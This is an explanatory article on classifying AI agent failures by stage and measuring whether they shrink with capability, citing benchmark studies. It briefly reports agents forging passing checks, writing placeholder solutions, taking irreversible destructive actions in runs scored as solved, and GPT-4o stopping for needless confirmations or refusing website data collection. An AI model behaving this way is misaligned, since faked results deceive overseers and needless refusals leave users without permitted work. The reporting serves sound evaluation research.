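# Which Stages of AI Agent Error Shrink with Capability and Which Persist

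## The four stages of an agent's work and where errors enter

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, deciding what to do and acting. Some agents write and test software, some operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and some drive cars or move robot arms. An agent can fail by misreading its surroundings, misjudging what will happen next, choosing the wrong steps, or carrying out the right steps badly. Researchers sort failures by stage because each stage needs different fixes, and because a stronger model may eliminate most errors at one stage but few at another.

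*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works. A program called the harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to a language model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a final answer. Because the prompt keeps growing and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. An agent is therefore a model plus a harness, and errors can come from either.

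*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026) describes the same loop as a chain of functions. At each step the agent receives an observation x and retrieves relevant context c from its memory. A reasoning function produces an interpretation r = R(x, c), and a planning function turns the goal g into a plan P(g, r, c). The agent picks an action from the plan, a tool carries it out, and the result goes into memory for the next step. An error can enter at any link. No function in the chain estimates what an action will do, so any forecasting has to happen inside R and P.

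### One task, four ways to fail

Suppose an agent has to file an expense claim for a hotel stay. It must read the receipt, fill in a web form, get a manager's approval and submit the claim.

Perception means forming a correct picture of the current state from what the agent observes and remembers. If the receipt shows €184 and the agent records €134, it has made a perception error. Perception also includes grounding, which links a description such as "the Save button" to the right place on a screen, and state tracking, which keeps the agent's information correct after things change or leave view.

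Prediction means estimating what will happen next, including the effects of the agent's own actions. This company's form locks on submission, so an agent that submits it planning to correct the cost centre afterwards can't do so, even if it read every field correctly.

Planning means interpreting the goal and deciding which steps to take and in what order. An agent makes a planning error if it has the rule about the manager's approval in its context but never asks for the approval.

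Execution means carrying out the chosen steps through tool calls, code, clicks or movements. An agent makes an execution error if, for example, it has the correct amount and intends to enter it under "Total" but types it under "Tax".

All four runs (a run is one attempt at one task) end with a bad claim, and the rejection notice may look the same each time. A real case shows that the visible mistake can come long after its source. In *Fine-MFA*, Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) annotated 270 failed runs by agents that work from images, including one on a reimbursement task. At step 26 the agent misread a grade B on a worksheet as an A, so at step 75 it applied the full allowance instead of 80% of it, and at step 83 it entered an inflated amount. Anyone who looked only at step 83 might suspect execution, though the agent made no typing error. The mistakes at steps 75 and 83 are cascade errors,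 which follow from an earlier one.

Errors often seem to enter early. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. The paper placed 34 of the faults in issuing and executing operations, 24 in deliberation and 10 in taking in results. But in 26 of those 34, the fault lay in the agent's stock of goals, plans and facts rather than in a tool or a file, so most were not simple execution slips. A language model did the annotation and rated its confidence as high for only 38 records, so the split between stages is less certain than the counts suggest.

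### Boundary cases

The same visible mistake can belong to either of two stages. The stage usually depends on what the agent had recorded, or had evidently decided, just before it acted.

A perception error is a mistake about the current state of the environment, whereas a prediction error is about what will happen next. If an agent submits a form expecting to be able to edit it afterwards, and the form locks, the agent has made a prediction error. If the page already shows a lock notice and the agent keeps trying to edit, it has made a perception error.

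The missing approval is a perception error if the agent overlooked the approval rule on the page, and a planning error if it noted the rule but still left the step out. *TRAIL* (2025), a scheme for labelling errors in agents' logs, instead puts misread tool output under reasoning, which makes perception errors look rarer than they are.

An agent can click the wrong field because of an error in either perception or execution. If it mistook the "Tax" box for the "Total" box, grounding failed, which is a perception error. If it located the right box but the click landed on a neighboring one, execution failed. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) counts an action aimed at a nonexistent page element as a perception failure, although the log records only an invalid action.

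Prediction and planning errors are the hardest to distinguish. An agent may submit a form before the approval arrives because it wrongly expects to be able to attach the document later, which is a prediction error. It may also submit early after having correctly noted that the form locks on submission, which is a planning error. Without the agent's written reasoning, an observer cannot tell which error occurred.

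A click that changes nothing can result from an error in either prediction or execution. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* reports that 34% of actions left the page unchanged and interprets this as poor understanding of what actions do, which is a prediction error. But the page would also stay unchanged if the agent mistakenly clicked a neighbouring element that does nothing, which is an execution error.

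The line between planning and execution is better settled. Zhao and colleagues distinguish choosing the wrong target from choosing the right one but acting on another. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) similarly treats a bad choice of tool in the plan as a planning failure and calling the right tool with malformed arguments as an execution failure. Opening the mileage form for a hotel bill would be a planning failure, while entering the date in a format that the correct form rejects would be an execution failure.

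Rules like these improve agreement between annotators but leave some disagreement. In a pilot, Li and colleagues found agreement of only about 0.3 to 0.4 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After they tightened the rules, a second annotator working blind agreed with the original labels for the stage of failure at 0.69 on records from GitHub and 0.61 on records from research papers.

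### Where the division comes from

The stages come from robotics. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalls that in the mid-1980s most AI researchers divided a mobile robot's control system into three parts. A sensing system turned raw sensor data into a model of the world, a planner turned that model and a goal into a plan, and an execution system turned the plan into actions. In this "sense-plan-act" scheme, information flowed only one way. The world could change while the robot was still planning, and after an unexpected outcome the robot kept executing the remaining steps even though they no longer fit the situation. Gat reports that this was called "running researcher syndrome" because researchers had to chase the robot to reach its emergency stop button. The loop in Codex avoids this problem by returning every result to the model before the next decision.

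Prediction was not a separate stage in that scheme. In the layered designs that followed, Gat places algorithms that predict the future in the same component as the planner. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, still use three stages in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They trace accident-causing mistakes to sensing or planning and regard acting as largely solved by control theory. But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the traditional driving system as separate subsystems for perception, prediction, planning and control. A separate prediction subsystem makes sense on a road, where the right decision depends on what other drivers are about to do.

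Many newer systems have no such modules. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) surveys "end-to-end" designs, in which a single neural network maps sensor data to actions or planned trajectories. Language-model agents are similar, since one query can include a screenshot and return a click. A stage is therefore a function that can fail, whether or not a separate component performs it. A car without a prediction module can still misjudge what a cyclist will do, but engineers lose the interface between modules where they could have checked whether the perception system detected the cyclist.

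### How published schemes divide the work

No standard list of stages exists for language-model agents. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) sorted 104 failed runs by phase of the task. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defined ten failure modes under three headings. Li and colleagues built a grid that records when in the workflow a failure arose and which ability it involved.

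| Scheme | Main categories | Where a misreading goes | Where failed checking goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Planning, execution, response generation | Often execution, as flawed code | Planning (repeating failed steps) or response generation (running out of rounds) |
| Bi and colleagues | Reasoning, control flow, action | Reasoning | Control flow (stopping too early, looping) |
| Li and colleagues | Five workflow stages crossed with six capabilities | Perception, at any workflow stage | Self-regulation |
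| Zhao and colleagues | Observation, representation, internal state, reasoning, action, verification | Observation or representation | Verification |
| Wang and colleagues | Eight phases from scoping the task to auditing it | Observing and integrating results | Verification or recovery |

The differences change how many errors are counted at each stage. One agent studied by Lu and colleagues had to count the functions listed on a website, and wrote code that assumed every HTML tag of a certain type marked a function. Some of the tags served other purposes, so the count was wrong. Lu and colleagues classify this as an execution error because the code was faulty. It could equally be classified as a perception error, because the code correctly implemented the agent's mistaken understanding of the page.

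None of the five schemes has a main category for prediction. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), which merged over sixty named error categories from 27 papers into six clusters, doesn't have one either. Prediction errors end up under planning, reasoning or action in such schemes, so the scarcity of reported prediction errors is weak evidence that agents predict well.

The share of errors found at each stage depends as much on where researchers collect failures as on how they label them. In Li and colleagues' grid, actuation (their term for performing actions) accounts for 65.5% of failures taken from GitHub but 17.4% of those taken from research papers. Misinterpreted observations account for 1.0% and 8.6%, respectively. Li and colleagues caution that such gaps may reflect what people notice and report. A crashed tool call produces an error message that a developer can paste into a bug report,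 while a misread table often produces no error message.

Some failures originate outside the agent's four stages. Faults in external tools and services made up 26.3% of the GitHub records. Wang and colleagues scanned a public collection of failed runs and found that in 26 of 58 hand-built cases, the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written, which a better planner would not have prevented.

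### Checking and recovery

Checking means testing whether a step or a finished result does what the task requires, and recovery means completing the task after an error. Both can happen at more than one stage. The expense agent can compare its recorded amount with the receipt, test its plan against the company's rules, or read the form back before submitting. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide from the team behind the coding agent Claude Code, describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, checks its work and repeats if needed. After changing a web page, for example, the agent should open the page, click the new button and take screenshots before and after.

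Roboticists had the same idea earlier. Gat argues that nobody can build algorithms that never fail on real robots, and that designers should aim for algorithms that always detect a failure so that other components can correct it.

This complicates any tally of errors by stage. If the agent types the amount under "Tax", reads the form back and fixes the mistake, the run succeeds and the execution error doesn't appear in a count of failed runs. If it doesn't read the form back, the run fails, and an annotator could blame either the typing or the missing check. Recorded execution failures can therefore fall because agents execute better or because they check better.

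### What "capability" can mean

Claims that errors shrink with capability conflate at least four things: the size of the model, the tools and harness around it, its training, and how much computation it uses at run time through longer reasoning, more steps or repeated attempts.

Lu and colleagues varied the agent framework, the limit on rounds and the model on the same 34 tasks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, success ranged from 38% to 50% across three frameworks, so the framework mattered even with the model held fixed. Raising the limit on rounds from three to ten helped a great deal, but raising it further helped very little. The smaller GPT-4o mini did as well or better in every framework, at 50% to 59%. These are 2024 models and the largest gap between them was four tasks, so the result is not a case against larger models. The gap arose because GPT-4o often produced a valid plan and then stopped,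 either to ask for needless confirmation or to refuse to collect data from a website. Those look like habits from training, but a comparison based only on size would have attributed their effect to size.

A harness can matter for recent models too. Zhao and colleagues had five models diagnose failed runs, first alone and then with a harness that let them look up records and images. All five scored higher with the harness, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 went from 9 to 29 on a 100-point scale.

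Training and run-time computation are harder to separate, because each can stand in for the other. Qi and colleagues describe how reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, led DeepSeek-R1 to reason at greater length, checking itself and backtracking, which increased the computation it used on each problem. They also describe a method that searches through many lines of reasoning and then trains the model on the preferred steps. This training reduces the computation needed at run time, because a single ordinary pass then comes close to the quality of the search.

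## How to tell whether errors at a stage have shrunk

Suppose an old agent and a new one attempt the same 100 tasks and fail only at perception or planning. The old agent misreads the situation in 60 tasks, reaches planning in the other 40 and plans badly in 20 of those, so it succeeds at 20. The new agent misreads the situation in 5 tasks, reaches planning in the other 95 and plans badly in 20 of those, so it succeeds at 75.

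| Measure of planning errors | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures (planning failures out of all failures) | 20 of 80, or 25% | 20 of 25, or 80% |
| Count of planning failures | 20 | 20 |
| Conditional error rate (planning failures out of tasks that reach planning) | 20 of 40, or 50% | 20 of 95, or about 21% |

Planning errors make up a much larger share of all errors than before, and their count is unchanged, but their conditional rate has fallen by more than half. The conditional rate is the measure that describes the planner. If the planner still failed half the time, it would have spoiled 47 or 48 of the 95 tasks instead of 20, so the new agent plans better. The share rose only because the new agent stopped making most of its perception errors. An engineer can use the share to find where the remaining failures are, but it is a poor guide to whether planning has improved.

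The conditional rate can mislead too. The new agent plans at least 55 tasks on which the old one never reached the planning stage. If tasks with confusing screens also tend to need complicated plans, the tasks that reach the new agent's planner are harder on average, and its conditional rate could rise even though it would do better on any given task. A fairer comparison uses only the tasks that both agents read correctly, of which there are at least 35 here.

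### Early failures hide later ones

We learn almost nothing about how well an agent would have planned from a run that fails at perception. Fixing the early problem exposes later errors that look new.

*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of this. The researchers recorded the first subtask that went wrong in each of 142 failed runs on five sets of office-style tasks, then improved the agents' tools without changing the models. On 30 tasks with medical records, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had failed 11 times, and in 10 of those it had not found all the data it needed. Often the tool had returned only some of a patient's records and the agent hadn't realised that there were more. Once the tools reported how many records existed and how many the agent had retrieved, these 10 failures disappeared. But five runs now failed, four of them because the agent hit the limit on how much text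 it could process. None of the original 11 had failed that way. The new failures appeared because earlier runs had gone wrong before they collected enough data to reach the limit, not because the model had become worse at staying within it.

The choice of tasks matters as much. GPT-4.1 failed six times on the 30 customer-management tasks in the same study, before any tools were improved, and five of those failures came from hitting a limit. Someone who tested it on medical records one year and customer management the next would conclude that it had become better at finding data and worse at staying within limits, although the model was the same.

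The mix of errors also changes when researchers replace a benchmark that agents have mostly solved with a harder one, even if the agent stays the same. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks with runs of roughly 30 actions, with OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks take a person a median of 1.6 hours. Longer tasks give an agent more facts to forget and more chances to drift from the goal. Published error shares from different years therefore can't show a trend unless old and new agents ran the same tasks.

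### Root errors and cascade errors

The failed runs discussed so far each had one error. Researchers who count every mistake in a run face another problem, because one mistake often causes several others. Mistakes caused by an earlier one are cascade errors, and the rest are root errors. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a software library is installed may issue five commands that all fail. A simple tally would count one false assumption and five bad commands, though correcting the assumption would have prevented the five failures.

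*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds in an analysis of 2,518 runs. Of these, 1,851 were on TerminalBench, where agents work through a text command line; 565 were on versions of SWE-bench, where they repair real software; and 102 were on BixBench, where they analyse biological data. The terminal and software agents used 2025 models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

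A step counted as a mistake if the agent committed to a thought or action rather than just looking something up, the decision was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. For the terminal and software runs, the researchers also checked existing labels for every step. This produced 6,967 classified mistakes, none from the biology runs, where annotators marked only the first mistake.

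People identified which steps were wrong, but a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, classified each mistake into one of 88 predefined types, grouped in ten families, and labeled it as root or cascade. Of the 88 types, 78 occurred.

| Family | Share of the 6,967 mistakes | Root errors within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning and strategy | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning and inference | 10.8% | 69% |
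| Tool and environment | 6.9% | 75% |
| Metacognition (such as failing to change a bad approach) | 4.3% | 19% |
| Termination (such as stopping too early) | 2.7% | 62% |
| Verification and testing | 2.6% | 43% |
| Perception | 1.5% | 51% |
| Memory and context | 1.2% | 74% |
| Output and formatting | 0.9% | 68% |

Action mistakes, such as commands the system rejects and repeats of commands that already failed, are by far the most common, but about two thirds of them are cascade errors. Of the first mistakes in 1,122 runs, 46% were in reasoning or planning and only 24% were in action.

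Action is the largest family of errors even after cascade errors are excluded. Multiplying the two columns of the table gives roughly 1,100 root errors in action, against about 770 in planning and 520 in reasoning. An agent that planned perfectly would still make many of those 1,100 errors.

The families also match the four stages only loosely, and there is no family for prediction. Rahman and colleagues classify false assumptions about files or the system as reasoning errors, and wrong beliefs about which tools are installed as tool and environment errors. Many of these are perception errors as defined here, because the agent has a wrong picture of the current state, so the 1.5% figure for perception is too low.

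#### How one mistake leads to the next

In software engineering, the agents' next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, or about 14 times as often. In terminal work, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%, or about 11 times as often.

Some of that increase would appear even if no mistake caused another. Wrong steps cluster in harder runs, so a step that follows a wrong one is more likely to come from a hard run and to be wrong for that reason. The published counts allow a rough estimate of this effect. All 6,257 wrong steps in the terminal data fall in 829 of the 1,851 runs. If every run were equally long and the wrong steps were scattered at random across those 829, a wrong step would raise the chance that the next one is wrong by a factor of less than three. The measured factor is 11, so the split between clean and flawed runs explains only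 a small part of the increase. Hard stretches within a run could explain some of the rest, but the most natural interpretation is that mistakes lead to more mistakes.

Root errors made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run, 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. Benchmarks with longer tasks will therefore tend to produce more cascade errors, so an agent can issue more bad commands on them even if it has not become worse at issuing commands.

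#### Recovery, and runs with no clear first mistake

The agents still solved the task in 343 of the 1,122 runs with a first mistake (30.5%). This average depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because the rate was 72% in software engineering but 19% in terminal work, and most of the runs were terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback. Software agents can use tests to check whether a repair worked, whereas terminal tasks offer fewer such signals. The biology agents did poorly at both noticing and repairing their mistakes.

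In 38.5% of runs with a first mistake, the agent never acknowledged it in its written reasoning. Within each field, agents that noticed a mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't: 76% of both groups in software engineering, and 18% against 16% in terminal work. When Rahman and colleagues pooled the fields, agents that noticed a mistake seemed to do worse, because most of them were in terminal runs, where few agents recover.

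In 588 of the failed runs (43%), the annotators found no single decisive mistake, and the failure built up gradually. The finding about what starts failures applies only to the other 57%. Looking at the last step doesn't help much in locating the error either, because that step looked correct on its own in about 84% of failed terminal and software runs.

Rahman and colleagues pooled results from their models instead of comparing older models with newer ones. Their figures show where agents of that generation went wrong. To learn which errors have declined, someone would have to repeat the analysis on the same tasks with later models.

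### How reliable the labels are

All of these measures depend on assigning errors to the right stage. To test this, Rahman and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, classify the same mistakes. The two models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81 on which third of the run a mistake fell in, 0.66 on its family and 0.64 on whether it was a root or cascade error. It was only 0.30 on the exact type, so the researchers draw no conclusions from single types. The two models also come from the same developer and may share blind spots, in which case even 0.66 overstates how reliable the classifications are.

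Modest labelling errors can create a false trend. If an annotator mistook one in five perception errors for planning errors, and one in five planning errors for perception errors, they would record 28 planning failures for the old agent from the start of this section and 17 for the new one. Planning failures would seem to have fallen by 39%, though each agent actually had 20. The false decline arises because the old agent made many more perception errors, so more of them were mislabelled as planning errors.

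Human annotators also have trouble agreeing on whether an agent failed. Dong and colleagues asked two language models and two groups of people to review failed runs by computer-use agents. The models agreed fairly well on whether the agent had really failed (0.71), but much less on why (0.41). The people reviewed a set of 104 runs that included every case on which the models had disagreed. Agreement on whether the agent had really failed was only 0.59 between the two human groups, and 0.19 to 0.32 between people and models. Agreement would be higher on an ordinary sample, because this one deliberately included many hard cases.

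Some disagreements arise because annotators define the error differently. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault that led to each failure, whereas earlier annotators of the same runs had marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. In 37 of 88 runs, the earliest fault came before the marked step. Both answers can be right, but using one rule for the old agent and the other for the new would make the comparison invalid.

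#### Whether AI judges can do the labelling

People can't read enough long runs themselves, so researchers increasingly use language models to find the errors. Rahman and colleagues built a test called TRAVERSE to measure how well models do this. It contains 1,423 of their 2,518 runs, balanced between failed and correct runs. They asked six leading models from early 2026 to identify the step with the first mistake.

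The best results were 26.8% on software engineering, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 32.3% on terminal work, by GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's score on software engineering rose from 21.9% to 48.7% when any answer within three steps of the right one counted. On the biology tasks, where runs average about ten steps, it found the exact step in 63.2% of failed runs. The judges can often roughly locate the error, which may be enough for debugging but not for separating a misreading from the bad plan that followed one step later.

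The judges also err in different directions. On software engineering, about 39% of the runs that GPT-5.5 flagged as flawed were correct, while Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two thirds of the flawed runs. If a researcher used one judge for last year's agent and another for this year's, the change of judge alone could look like progress or decline.

Later models have not solved the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested five, and the best overall, GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness, scored 39 out of 100 for locating the original error and 36 for classifying it, with partial credit for near misses. It scored 76 for supporting its diagnosis with evidence from the run. A judge can therefore document the wrong error well, and a reader who checks only whether the evidence is real would accept the diagnosis.

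Low scores for general-purpose judges don't mean that the errors are impossible to find, because a model trained for the task can do better. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to label every step of a run as correct or wrong. It first imitated worked analyses and then learned by reinforcement, with a reward that multiplied the fraction of correct steps it left alone by the fraction of wrong steps it caught. This product gives zero to a model that calls every step correct, whereas an average would give it half marks. Scout has only 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, but it located the first mistake in a run better than the much larger leading models did. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, using Scout's ratings to choose among several attempts at a task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose.

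### When the benchmark is wrong

Sometimes a benchmark records a failure when the agent made no error. *Beyond the Leaderboard* treats faulty measurement as a separate cluster of failures, alongside problems with planning and tools. Dong and colleagues estimated how common faulty measurement is by re-examining 150 runs that five computer-use benchmarks had scored as failures.

They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 16 runs the agent had done what the task required but the automatic checker rejected the result, and in seven the task was broken. For example, one web agent correctly listed five book recommendations and was still marked as failing. A desktop task required the agent to report the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery. The rate of wrong verdicts varied from 21.7% on WebArena and AssistantBench to zero on WorkArena, but each figure comes from fewer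 than 25 runs, so the differences between benchmarks are uncertain.

Such mistakes matter more as agents improve. Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* illustrates this with a program that recognises photographs of cats. If 0.6% of the photographs are mislabelled, they make up 6% of the program's errors when its overall error rate is 10%, but 30% when the rate falls to 2%. Likewise, a fixed number of broken tasks in an agent benchmark makes up a larger share of failures as agents improve. For a strong agent, a large part of the planning or execution errors that seem to persist may come from flaws in the benchmark.

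Benchmarks can also err in the agent's favour, and a count of failed runs misses those errors. Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so they have no estimate of false passes. Rahman and colleagues found some runs in which agents faked success, for instance by writing a placeholder solution or forging a passing check. Between 3 and 14 runs scored as solved, depending on which model judged them, also included an irreversible, destructive action.

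After removing the wrong and unclear verdicts, Dong and colleagues sorted the 122 real failures by cause. Checking and feedback accounted for 39.3%, planning for 35.2%, and execution and grounding together for 13.9%. Rahman and colleagues put 45.1% of mistakes under action, but much of the gap comes from differences in how the two teams counted and classified errors. Dong and colleagues counted only the earliest decisive error in each run, which excludes most cascade errors. In their largest category, agents keep repeating an action that has no effect, such as one that clicked the same button 27 times. They class this as a failure to use feedback, while Rahman and colleagues put repeated failed commands under action. The tasks also differed, so we can't tell from these figures whether execution is a large or small problem.

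### Oracle substitution

Oracle substitution is a stronger test that doesn't require anyone to decide which stage caused a failure. An experimenter replaces one stage's output with the correct answer, runs the rest of the system as usual and measures how much success rises. If success barely rises when perception is perfect, perception errors were not what limited the agent.

Engineers used the method on simpler systems long before language-model agents existed. In lecture slides for a Stanford course, Ng applies it to a program that recognises faces through a chain of components and is right 85% of the time. Removing the background perfectly raises accuracy to 85.1%. Also detecting the face perfectly raises it to 91%, and then locating the eyes perfectly raises it to 95%. An engineer planning to spend months on background removal would learn that it could add at most 0.1 percentage points.

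The same idea can assign individual failures to components. In his book, Ng suggests correcting the first component's output and attributing the failure to that component if the final answer becomes right. Otherwise the engineer corrects the second component's output too, and so on down the chain. The order affects the result, because if correcting either of two components would have fixed the failure, the method always attributes it to the earlier one.

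Oracle substitution also needs care when used to test whether a stage has improved. In the example with two agents, perfect planning would raise the old agent from 20 successes to 40 and the new one from 75 to 95. Both gain 20, the number of tasks each plans badly, even though the new planner is much better. Like the error count, the gain measures how many more tasks would succeed if the stage were perfect. To compare the planners, an experimenter should instead give both agents perfect perception. Both would then have to plan the same 100 tasks, and if their conditional failure rates held, the old agent would fail about 50 and the new one about 21.

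*Alpha* (2026) compared a language model that planned for a robot arm with a scripted planner that served as the oracle, in 75 matched pairs of runs. The oracle succeeded in 64% of its runs and the language model in 44%, but the whole gap came from 15 pairs that tested corrupted planner output. In the other 60 pairs, which tested normal conditions and physical or perceptual faults, both succeeded in 55% of runs, so better planning would not have helped. However, these tasks may be too simple to reveal much about planning, since two such different planners always got the same result on them.

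#### Why the gains need not add up

Even when the stages don't influence each other, adding up the gains from fixing each one alone underestimates the gain from fixing them all. The old agent succeeds at 20 of 100 tasks because it perceives 40% of them correctly and plans half of those well. Perfect perception alone would raise its successes to about 50, a gain of 30, and perfect planning alone to 40, a gain of 20. Fixing both would raise them to 100, a gain of 80, because many tasks need both repairs.

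Gains from fixing different stages can also overlap. If an agent misreads an amount, either better perception or a better final check could prevent the run from failing. Each fix would look valuable on its own, but adding their gains together would count the same run twice.

In real systems, stages influence each other, which makes the effect of correcting one harder to predict. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a program that wrote captions for photographs. One component listed the objects in the picture, a second used the list to write possible captions without seeing the picture, and a third chose the best caption. The researchers paid people online to correct each component's output. Correcting the choice of caption improved results by 27%, correcting the list of objects by 18%, and correcting the possible captions by 3%. The designers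 had expected the list of objects to matter most.

Some corrections made the captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the program had wrongly listed a computer. When people supplied an accurate list, the second component rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person instead. A later component can come to depend on an earlier one's errors, so if an oracle lowers success at first, that doesn't show the earlier stage was harmless.

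*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements interacted strongly in agents that direct a simulated household robot. A rule-based program carried out every agent's commands without error, except for faults the researchers injected. The program was therefore already an oracle for execution, yet the best of ten models, GPT-6 Astra, completed only 42.1% of the 870 tasks, compared with 95.4% for people. In a smaller model, adding a controller that limited repeated attempts raised success by 3.9 percentage points, and adding a memory combined with a check after each action raised it by 5.4. Adding all of them raised it by 18.8 points, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Without the controller, the memory and checks made the agent so cautious that it often ran out of steps, and the controller stopped it from wasting them.

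Oracles for different stages also give different amounts of help. In the same study, telling agents the true state of every visible object raised success by 2.1 to 3.6 points, while telling them whether their last action had worked raised it by 6.8 to 12.4. Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that agents are worse at judging results than at perceiving objects, because knowing whether an action worked bears more directly on what to do next. This problem is worse with an oracle for planning. An agent that is given the best next step no longer needs to work out the current state or predict what its action will do, so the gain also reflects the removal of perception and prediction errors.

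Comparisons between models also need to start from similar success rates, because a model that already succeeds at most tasks has little room to improve. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) made the starting rates roughly equal by giving larger models longer tasks. A perfect planning hint then helped small and large models by similar amounts. Changing the harness to replace the history of the run with a short, accurate summary helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but harmed those with 14 and 32 billion.

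Rakhsha and colleagues ran these tests in three simple games, including one where the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes, because a program can calculate the best move at any point. Real tasks often have many good solutions, and nobody can write down the correct next step for every situation an agent might reach. For office work or software development, experimenters can usually supply only part of the right answer, such as the location of a button or the result of a test.

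## Perception: reading the screen and keeping track of what is true

Perception involves locating things on the screen (grounding), reading what they say, and keeping facts correct over time (state tracking). An agent can be good at one and bad at another. Between 2024 and 2026, agents became much better at locating ordinary buttons and boxes, but the evidence on reading and state tracking is more mixed.

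### From a screenshot to a click

The harness captures the screen as an image, for example 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and may shrink it. The vision part of the model divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language part processes these numbers together with the instruction and the history of the run, then writes the next action as text. On the OSWorld benchmark, that text is Python code that controls the mouse and keyboard, according to the research institute Epoch AI. For example, a line of code might click at x = 750, y = 500. The harness runs the code and takes a new screenshot.

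Shrinking the image makes small targets harder to hit. At 40% of its original size, the screen is 768 by 432 pixels, and an icon 16 pixels wide shrinks to about 6. A model that finds the icon at (300, 200) in the small image has to multiply both numbers by 2.5 to get the real position, so a one-pixel error becomes 2.5 pixels. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, tested several image sizes on a tenth of the tasks. Agents that worked from plain screenshots did better with sharper images.

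*OSWorld-Human* (2025) describes two agents, Agent S2 and GTA1, that divide the work between two models. A large model looks at the screenshot and describes the next step in words, such as "click the Save button". A much smaller vision model, trained for grounding, converts the description into coordinates. A missed click can therefore come from a vague description or from a bad conversion.

The harness can also spare the model from working out coordinates. Many programs supply an accessibility tree, a list of the elements on the screen with each one's name, text, position and size. The tree exists mainly for screen-reading software, but the model can copy positions from it. Or the harness can draw a numbered box around each element, and the model replies with a number. However, some software has no usable tree, and a tree has no entry for a target such as a point on a photograph. Xie and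 colleagues suspect that numbered boxes add more noise than help on a crowded spreadsheet.

### Locating elements on OSWorld, 2024 to 2026

OSWorld originally had 369 tasks in programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. A script checks the final state of the computer, so the route the agent took doesn't matter. Computer science students who didn't know the software or the tasks completed 72.36% of the tasks. The best model in Xie and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4, completed 12.24% using the accessibility tree, without seeing the screen. Their best score from screenshots alone was 5.80%.

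Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed runs by agents built on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The agents often wrote a correct plan in the comments of their code and then clicked in the wrong place. Choosing the wrong coordinates for a correctly described button is a grounding error, though Xie and colleagues call it weak execution. One missed click often led to others. Some agents clicked repeatedly near the same spot until they ran out of steps, while others opened an unwanted program and couldn't get back.

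Bad clicks were common, but fixing them would not have made these agents competent. When GPT-4V received the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot, its success rate rose from 5.26% to 12.17%. Even with the location of everything on the screen, it failed about seven tasks in eight. It often didn't know the software, for example which menu in an image editor reduces brightness. Adding the tree is an imperfect test of what accurate perception would achieve, since it also adds thousands of words to the prompt, and Google's Gemini Pro Vision did worse with it than without it. But the result fits the pattern in which an early error hides later ones.

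The success of the agents in this study also depended on the screen layout. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which an agent succeeded about half the time, then moved the window, shrank it or cluttered the screen with other programs. The success rate fell by 60% to 80%.

A year later, *OSWorld-Human* attributed 23% of the errors made by GTA1, which used OpenAI's o3 as its planner, to poor visual grounding. In one task, grounding errors added up to 30 steps. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the original OSWorld benchmark.

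The published figures for grounding errors do not form a trend, because each study counted something different:

| Study | Agents | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4V agents on OSWorld | Failed runs that contain inaccurate clicks | Over 75% |
| *OSWorld-Human* | GTA1 with o3 on OSWorld | Errors caused by poor visual grounding | 23% |
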